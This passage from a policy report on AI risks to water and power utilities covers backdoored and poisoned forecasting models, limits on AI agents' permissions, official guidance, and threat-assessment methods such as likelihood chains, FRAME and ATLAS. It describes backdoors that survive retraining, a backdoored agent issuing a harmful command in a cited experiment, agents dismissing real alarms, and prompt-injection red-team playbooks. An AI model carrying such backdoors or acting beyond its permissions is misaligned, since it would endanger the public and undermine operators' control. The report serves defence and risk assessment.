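Further training weakened some of the experimental backdoors described earlier but not others, and it worked fastest when the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. A utility that doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the backdoor is gone, so replacing a suspect model is safer than training it further.

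### Separation and one-way data flows

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners recommend that plants send data out to an AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. One way to enforce this is a data diode, a device with a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other. An intruder who took over the AI server could read the plant's outgoing data but couldn't send a command back through the diode.

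Such equipment costs money and makes remote maintenance harder. Some new control devices also need an internet connection for their built-in AI. CISA advises operators to ask whether a product can work on site without that connection, and to keep control over when its AI features are on. It also warns that collecting operating data in one place creates a target, because the data could help an attacker plan more precise damage.

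One-way flows are much better at stopping intrusion than poisoning, since the forecast still has to get back to the plant. If an operator reads it on an office computer and types it into the control system, a false forecast gets in as easily as a true one. A narrow return channel can limit the damage. One that accepts only 24 numbers a day, each within a fixed range, could carry a bad forecast but not a malicious program.

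CISA gives no figures for how many attacks separation prevents. The July 2026 attacks on water systems offer some indirect evidence, since the intruders used controllers that were directly exposed to the internet.

### Independent sensors and a stored model

CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings and their own senses. At a water tank, this could mean reading a mechanical gauge. A second electronic sensor connected to the same PLC would be a weaker check, because an intruder who controlled the PLC could make both show the same false level.

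According to CISA, operators should also decide in advance when a process will return to conventional control, and keep a "known good state" to restore. For the forecasting model, that state would include an approved copy stored offline with its hash. Engineers could run the stored model alongside the current one and investigate whenever their forecasts differ by more than, say, 5%. This might reveal poisoning introduced at the last retraining, but not a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared.

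The stored copy also gets out of date as demand changes, so engineers need to replace it occasionally. If they replace it too soon, they may save a poisoned model as the good one. Keeping several versions of different ages reduces that danger and costs little. Staff also need to practise running the plant by hand in case they cannot trust any version.

### Limits on AI agents

Restricting an AI agent's permissions can limit the damage from a backdoor that nobody has found. An agent that summarises alarms needs to read them, but it doesn't need to change setpoints or run programs from the internet. If its account couldn't do either, the harmful command in the experiment by Hu and colleagues would fail.

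On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on adopting AI agents, written with NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. According to NSA (2026), it covers the risks of agents in critical infrastructure, including defence. TechInformed reported that the guidance warns against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks. The December guidance is stricter about safety, stating that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. It also recommends that logs distinguish an AI's actions from those of people and other machines.

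Restricting an agent makes it less useful, so staff may gradually give it more access. A restricted agent can also do harm within its permissions. For example, one allowed to dismiss false alarms can dismiss a real one. Requiring a person to approve each action helps when there are few requests, but someone who has to approve 200 in a shift will probably stop reading them.

In October 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published ten voluntary practices with CISA and NSA for dealing with AI agents that go wrong. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

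### Where official guidance stands

The May and December 2025 documents remain the main joint guidance on AI training data and on AI in OT. The 2026 guidance on agents supplements them. NIST is also working on more specific advice. In April, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined plans for a version of the agency's general AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft catalogue of attacks on machine learning and ways to reduce them, followed on 9 November and is open for comment until 18 December.

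CISA acknowledges that international AI standards are mostly designed for office computing, not industrial equipment. Its December guidance is voluntary, but even binding rules don't guarantee action. Starks (2026) reports in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that government auditors found US federal agencies hadn't taken required steps to secure their own operational technology (OT). A coalition has urged CISA to issue a binding directive on OT security.

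Ordinary security has meanwhile become more urgent. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, says the agency has responded to numerous US incidents, some at critical infrastructure organisations, in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The agents make attacks faster and more numerous but exploit the same weaknesses as before. CISA therefore recommends familiar measures: connecting fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates promptly, using login methods that resist phishing and giving each account as little access as possible. These measures also help to protect a utility's training archive.

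### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Security must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the Act doesn't prescribe a method or a maximum error rate.

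Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. A demand forecast is harder to classify because it doesn't protect anything, but the Act's definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure endangers health and safety.

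The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for these systems on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027. It falls mainly on the company that supplies the system, although a utility that builds its own model can count as the supplier. Systems already on the market when the duty begins are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Old models in private utilities could therefore remain exempt for years.

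### Small utilities

Small utilities are the weak point because most security costs don't shrink with the number of customers. If a security specialist costs $150,000 a year, a utility with a million customers pays 15 cents per customer, while one with 2,000 pays $75. A small utility will probably share a contractor with its neighbours instead, and a mistake by that contractor can expose all of them.

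Sabin reported in October that many infrastructure operators have limited staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their equipment can interrupt service. Industrial systems may react badly to unexpected network traffic, so even a security scan needs planning. A large utility can test changes on spare equipment first, but a small one may not have any.

Under President Biden, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity measures at water utilities, but withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups, according to *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026). A security researcher quoted in the article said federal cuts and uncertainty about grants had left communities more vulnerable.

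By late October 2026, after that summer's attacks, the White House, leading AI companies and cybersecurity organisations had started programmes to reduce costs and provide resources, Sabin reported. One is a foundation to strengthen the cyber defences of US utilities, set up by the consultancy Accenture, the industrial security company Dragos and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. It is too early to tell how many small utilities these programmes will reach.

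A small utility is less likely than a large one to have built its own AI model, so exposed controllers and weak passwords are usually the more immediate danger. It may still buy a vendor's product that contains AI and have no one who can examine it. Shared testing would help. If 300 utilities buy the same forecasting product, one laboratory could examine it for all of them, though each utility would still have to protect the local records it uses for retraining.

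## What a threat assessment needs to cover

A threat assessment needs to estimate both how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. A small utility that cannot afford every defence needs this information to choose which to buy first, and a government with a limited budget needs it to choose which utilities to help. When GAO audited the first US assessments of AI risks to infrastructure in December 2024, it found that none measured both likelihood and harm.

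### The GAO audit of 17 assessments

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave nine federal departments and agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in the infrastructure sectors they oversee. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors on the US government's list and one for election infrastructure. GAO checked them for six activities that it drew from federal guidance.

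| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | Gaps in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two gave only part of it, and one of these listed no sources |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 did part of this and one did none of it. Only one assessment gave likelihoods |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | No assessment measured both likelihood and harm |
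| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One did none of this |
| Match those measures to the risks | 0 | Seven did part of this and ten did none of it |

The missing likelihoods caused many of the problems further down the table. An agency needs a likelihood to calculate the level of each risk, and it needs those levels to rank its risks. One assessment suggested backup systems and a kill switch for compromised AI, and another suggested tracking the data that models learn from. Both suggestions are sensible, but an operator with money for only one would not know which to choose.

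The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short and that they lacked data on a fast-changing technology. Most had also followed a DHS template that did not include likelihoods. CISA officials added that historical data might remain scarce, which would be harder to fix than the template.

GAO's definition of likelihood is too narrow for terrorism because it covers only the probability that a threat is capable of exploiting a weakness, not whether anyone will try. For example, a database administrator may be able to falsify a water utility's archive but have no wish to do so.

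DHS issued a better template in August 2024, with room for percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still didn't fully cover likelihood. DHS agreed to fix this and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. In February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with a new completion date of 31 March 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a government-wide review of infrastructure policy that began in March 2025. It expected final guidance from the review in June 2026, and agencies would then need more time to act on it.

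It is unclear whether the yearly assessments continued. In December 2024, DHS expected the agencies to complete a second round by the end of January 2025, but President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 that January, which ended the annual requirement. GAO's status note does not mention a second round. A January 2021 law still requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors, but an agency could meet that general duty without a separate assessment of AI.

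### The contents of an adequate assessment

GAO's six activities would suit almost any risk. An assessment of deliberate attacks on AI also has to describe the attackers, how they could reach the model, and what could stop a wrong output from causing physical harm. The table applies this to the water utility, with invented details.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI functions | What each model does, and whether it advises, monitors or controls | The model forecasts demand, and staff approve the pumping schedule |
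| Data and suppliers | Where training data, live data and models come from | A meter archive, one outside temperature feed and a vendor's base model |
| Attackers | Intent and capability, graded separately | A lone extremist is hostile but unskilled |
| Routes of access | How each attacker could reach the data, the model or its output | A contractor's remote account can edit the archive |
| Barriers | What would stop a wrong output, and what information each barrier uses | A level switch at the tank works without the forecast |
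| Consequences | How many people lose service or get hurt, and for how long | 5,000 people lose water for 12 hours |
| Detection and recovery | Time to notice harm, restore service and find the cause | Two hours, ten hours and six weeks |
| Confidence | The strength of the evidence for each judgement | High for the switch, which staff test every month, and low for the extremist's intent |
| Triggers for revision | Events that would make the assessment out of date | A new vendor, or a change to automatic control |

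The inventory has to record each model's authority over equipment as well as its purpose. In the first round, agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI and reported that their sectors had adopted it mainly for functions that were already partly automated. Carroll's *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository* lists typical uses in all 16 sectors, such as leak detection and water quality monitoring for water utilities. Such a list is a useful starting point, but "leak detection" could mean a model that sends a technician to inspect a pipe or one that closes a valve by itself.

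Analysts should grade intent and capability separately because a single score can give very different threats the same rating. A hostile group with no skills and a skilled employee with no grievance could both be rated "medium". The group becomes dangerous if it hires a specialist, and the employee if their loyalties change, so a utility would need to watch for different warning signs in each case.

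Recovery time can matter more than detection time. If 5,000 people lose water for two hours before staff notice and another ten hours afterwards, they lose 60,000 person-hours of service. Instant detection would save 10,000 of those, while halving the recovery time would save 25,000. With poisoned data, staff can often restore service long before they find the cause, for example by scheduling the pumps by hand. The assessment should record how long they can keep working this way.

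A threat assessment needs to state how confident the analyst is in each estimate, because equal probabilities can rest on very different evidence. An analyst might use hundreds of tests to estimate a 1% chance that a level switch fails, and a few news stories to estimate a 1% chance that an extremist targets the utility. New evidence could easily raise the second estimate tenfold, but it would probably change the first very little.

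A utility should update its threat assessment when circumstances change, as well as at each annual review. Replacing a model that advises operators with one that controls equipment directly immediately changes the consequences of an attack. Events elsewhere can matter just as much, such as the first confirmed case of a terrorist altering a working model, or the discovery of a backdoor in a product that the utility uses.

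### Estimating likelihood without recorded cases

A record with no attacks sets only a loose upper limit on their likelihood. If attacks happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). At a rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of a decade without an attack is e^(−3), or about 5%. Such a decade is therefore good evidence against rates above 0.3 a year, but it can't reliably distinguish a rate of 0.1 from 0.001. If investigators would recognise only half of all attacks, the limit doubles to 0.6. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful while operators are adopting AI and attackers are learning to use it.

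Analysts can better estimate the risk of an attack by breaking it into a chain of steps and estimating each one. Some steps resemble things that have happened before, even if the whole chain has not. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) uses this approach for attackers who use AI. It calculates the expected yearly loss from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For example, if 20 attackers each make three attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $2 million of damage per success, the expected loss is $6 million a year.

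One model splits the probability of a successful attack into steps from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The steps include getting into a network and moving between computers, and in the model the attacker has to succeed at every step.

Where there is no data, experts have to supply the estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, the specialists gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. One ransomware scenario required 50 such judgements from each person.

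The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. This disagreement is still a problem for assessments of terrorism, because the number of attempts is the quantity with the least evidence behind it. Some experts gave narrow ranges even though their estimates were far from the group's average, and one seems to have ignored the starting figure.

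For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Human experts also predicted much larger increases in total risk from AI, sometimes more than ten times larger. Both of the study's infrastructure scenarios rely on simulated experts, so they may understate the danger.

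Evidence from recorded attacks can replace some guesses. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced in October that ATT&CK now includes campaigns against US water utilities. Such records show how intruders get in and what they do next. They are good evidence about access to exposed controllers, but weaker evidence about access to a forecasting model on an office server. The July attacks also reveal little about how often terrorists would attempt such attacks if, as seems likely, a state-backed group carried them out.

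In a red-team exercise, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. The exercise can test what happens when real attackers try, but not how often they will. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes playbooks that help defenders imitate attacks on AI. The initial scenarios concern hidden instructions to an organisation's chatbot. A utility would have to design its own exercise for a forecasting model, for example by feeding a low forecast to a training copy of the control room and seeing whether the operators accept it.

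A few exercises can't establish that a barrier rarely fails. To conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than 10% of the time, a utility needs 29 realistic trials without a failure. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299. A utility can run that many trials of a level switch or a software limit, but it could hardly run that many exercises with control room staff. Several utilities could pool their results if their control rooms were similar enough.

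### A worked example

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the yearly probability that a terrorist causes a serious loss of water somewhere in a country by corrupting a utility's forecasting model. The figures below are invented to show the method and do not estimate the real risk. Each figure after the first row assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Link | Low | High | High divided by low |
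|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist makes an attempt in a given year | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| The attacker gains the necessary access | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| The attacker alters the model as intended | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 |
| The barriers to harm fail | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| All four | 0.0000005 | 0.0015 | 3,000 |

The low result is one event in two million years, and the high result is about one in 670 years. None of the four ranges looks unreasonable, but combining them makes the high result about 3,000 times the low one.

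The ends of that range are unlikely, because the analyst would have to be wrong in the same direction four times. If the errors are unrelated and every value in a range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, about 90% of results lie between 0.000004 and 0.00019, which is still a roughly 50-fold range. But a cautious analyst may lean towards the high figure at every link, which makes the extremes more likely. Murray and colleagues allow for this by taking all the figures in each simulated run from the same expert.

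To get a level of risk, the analyst needs to combine this result with the harm. If an attack would leave 100,000 people without water for a day, the expected harm is between 0.05 and 150 person-days a year. By this measure, a burst main that cuts off 2,000 people for a day every year would do more harm. But the average doesn't show how bad the rare event would be, and it leaves out fear, which is what a terrorist wants to cause. Decision-makers should therefore also see the probability that harm will exceed some serious level, an option that Murray and colleagues recommend considering.

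The largest sources of uncertainty are how often terrorists will attempt an attack and how likely the barriers are to fail, each with a tenfold range. The barriers are the better one to study because a utility can test them. Analysts can collect intelligence on intent, but they have few ways to check an estimate of how often terrorists will try something they have never been known to do. If tests narrowed the chance that the barriers fail to between 0.02 and 0.04, the overall range would shrink from 3,000-fold to 600-fold. Stronger barriers also protect against criminals, states and accidental errors, so the work is worthwhile even if no terrorist ever attempts an attack.

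The links may also depend on each other. Suppose nine attempts in ten come from outsiders, who gain access with probability 0.1, alter the model with probability 0.05 and get past the barriers with probability 0.01. The tenth comes from an insider, for whom these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. An analyst who averages each link over all attempts gets 0.18, 0.105 and 0.029, which multiply to about 0.0005. The correct probability is about 0.011, about 20 times higher.

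The averages are misleading because the mix of attackers changes along the chain. Insiders account for a tenth of the attempts but half of the successful entries, so the chance of altering the model after gaining access is 0.325, not 0.105. Calculating a separate chain for each type of attacker avoids this mistake. Barriers can also fail together if they rely on the same falsified data. The number of attempts can itself depend on the barriers, because a widely reported success may encourage imitators.

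### Risk models, FRAME and ATLAS

The models by Murray and colleagues come closest to measuring a level of risk, but they cover only attackers' use of AI, not attacks on AI. In their two infrastructure scenarios, capable and typically state-backed attackers move from an office network to a plant and sabotage it. The researchers excluded hobbyist hackers from infrastructure scenarios as unrealistic. That was probably reasonable in 2025 but looks less so after the August 2026 warning about AI-written scripts.

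The models measure harm only in dollars, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure can kill. The models also leave out how defenders would respond. The method does not work for completely new kinds of attack, because it multiplies a historical rate by the estimated increase from AI, and a historical rate of zero always gives a result of zero. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

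FRAME, a risk-scoring method for machine-learning systems, does deal with attacks on AI. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, designed it for people who know their own system but are not experts in attacks on machine learning. The owner chooses a type of attacker and answers a questionnaire about the system. For each kind of attack, the software then combines three things:

- *Feasibility.* It multiplies scores between 0 and 1 for the conditions that the attack requires, such as the ability to change training data.
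- *Success rate.* It looks up results for similar attacks in published research, giving closer matches more weight.
- *Impact.* It uses the owner's answers about how much each kind of failure would matter.

The output is a ranked list with scores from 0 to 10. One example is an attack on a shopping site's system for rating customer reviews, in which the attacker keeps rewording a review until it ranks highly. The attack scored 5.984, which fell to 1.795 after the researchers allowed for a defence that cut its success rate to 30%.

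A FRAME score is not a probability. The method rescales feasibility within each system so that the easiest attack gets 1, even if it is extremely difficult, and the hardest gets 0. Scores from different systems therefore aren't comparable. The method also doesn't account for how often anyone attempts an attack. Published success rates are probably too high, since researchers have more reason to publish attacks that work. In addition, 56% of the publications in the database concern computer vision, which is little help in assessing attacks on a demand forecast.

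The printed formula for impact also appears to be wrong. It subtracts the severity of each kind of harm from 1 and multiplies the results, so impact falls as the harm gets worse, the opposite of what the text describes. Subtracting the product from 1 would fix this. With severities of 0.5 and 0.8, the printed formula gives 0.1 and the corrected one gives 0.9. Anyone who builds a tool from the paper should check the formula first.

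Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems, two of which manage communications networks. None of the six was in power, water, transport or health care. Three specialists rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average, but they saw its rankings before judging them, which may have influenced their ratings. In a stronger test, the specialists would rank the attacks themselves, and the researchers would then compare the two lists.

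ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, describes techniques, defences and case studies but doesn't calculate risk. Since April 2026, MITRE has let users filter the techniques by maturity. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades of maturity. A feasible technique has worked in research, a demonstrated one has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and a realised one has appeared in a real attack.

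The ATLAS grading is valuable because it separates techniques shown only in the laboratory from those used in real attacks. But a "realised" technique may have been used only once, by a state against a chatbot. ATLAS does not measure how likely a terrorist is to use that technique against a water utility, or how much harm would follow. An analyst can use ATLAS to check that the list of access routes is complete, and FRAME to decide which routes to examine first. The analyst still needs evidence about particular attackers and a particular plant to estimate the attempt rate and assess the barriers.

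### The gap between two mandates

The sector assessments under Executive Order 14110 covered attacks on AI, but they were not required to address terrorists specifically. Two more recent initiatives in the US Congress concern terrorists but do not cover such attacks.

The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, H.R. 1736, would require DHS to report every year for five years on the terrorist threat from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), each report would have to analyse cases in which terrorists used such AI, or tried to, either to spread extremist messages and recruit people or to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Neither purpose includes corrupting a model, and a demand-forecasting model isn't generative AI. DHS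 could add other topics, but the bill's subject would still be terrorists' use of AI.

The House passed the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* by voice vote on 19 November 2025, and a Senate committee received it the next day (LegiScan, 2025). A Senate bill with the same title went to the same committee on 11 June 2026 (LegiScan, 2026). LegiScan lists no later action on either bill. Each will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

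In March 2026, August Pfluger, who chairs the House subcommittee on counterterrorism, asked GAO to examine how AI has changed what violent extremists can do, how it has changed the work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and how those agencies cooperate with technology companies (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). His letter does not show that GAO agreed to do the work. It mentions insiders and malicious hackers, but only as people who might use AI. GAO's covert tests of chatbots also concerned the use of AI to plan attacks.

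An agency could follow all of these instructions without assessing whether a terrorist might poison a utility's model. Classified work may cover the question, but utilities and the public would not know. Congress could close this gap by adding a clause to H.R. 1736 that requires each report to cover attacks on AI systems in critical infrastructure. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill, without that clause, would cost less than $500,000 over five years. DHS could also add terrorists to the attackers covered in its sector template.

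### Incident reporting and secrecy

Better reporting would replace some of the guesses in the chain with counts. Reports of failed attempts are useful too. If 40 utilities reported intrusions, and the intruder could have reached an AI model in ten of them, that would be direct evidence about access, even if nobody touched the models. If none of the intrusions caused serious disruption, a system that accepts only reports of serious disruption would miss all 40.

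In September 2024 MITRE launched a voluntary scheme for sharing information about AI incidents. CTID (2024), the MITRE centre that helped develop it, says that trusted contributors submit reports and receive anonymised data about other organisations' incidents. It compares the scheme with MITRE's existing programmes for sharing aviation safety data and software vulnerabilities. Anonymity encourages companies to admit embarrassing failures, but it can remove details an analyst needs, such as the type of plant or whether the model controlled anything.

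Voluntary reports cannot give a reliable rate of incidents, because nobody knows how many go unreported. Mandatory reporting gives a better estimate, but a reporting threshold based only on size would miss cases like the incident at the small British power plant. The threshold for AI incidents could instead depend on what happened, such as an unauthorised change to training data, a model file or an agent's permissions.

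Reports are also hard to combine if each organisation describes an incident differently. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a presentation to a NIST workshop in May, lists common data fields and standards for incident management among the topics to address. For attacks on AI in infrastructure, a common form should record motive separately from method and allow "unknown" as an answer. Otherwise a utility might have to choose between "terrorism" and "accident" weeks before investigators know which it was.

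Some secrecy is necessary, because a public list of utilities with weak barriers would help attackers choose targets. But if everything is secret, outsiders can't challenge a bad estimate, and utilities can't learn from each other's mistakes. H.R. 1736 is a reasonable compromise, requiring a public report with an optional classified annex. The public part of an assessment could give the method, the ranges of its estimates and the quality of the evidence, and the annex could name the plants and describe their weaknesses.

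### The danger of inflating the threat

Exaggerated claims often start with a real finding. Carroll writes that corrupting 0.01% of a dataset, for as little as $60, can "severely hamper" an AI system. In the research by Carlini and colleagues, $60 was the price of controlling that share of an image dataset, not of disabling a model. Carroll also says ATLAS has more than 1,500 attack vectors, but MITRE's September 2025 release contained 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies.

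An assessment is wrong if it counts a terrorist's use of a chatbot as an attack on AI, or a state's attack on a pump as terrorism. It is also misleading if it quotes only the top of a range. In the worked example, the same evidence produces both "one attack in 670 years" and "one in two million years", and a reader who sees only one of these figures cannot tell how uncertain the estimate is.

Overstating the threat does practical harm. A utility that spends its security budget on searching for backdoors may leave a controller exposed to the internet. Alarming official statements also make false claims of responsibility more believable.

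It would also be a mistake to dismiss the threat because nobody has recorded a case. If terrorists corrupted an infrastructure model once every four years on average, about 8% of decades would still pass without an attack.
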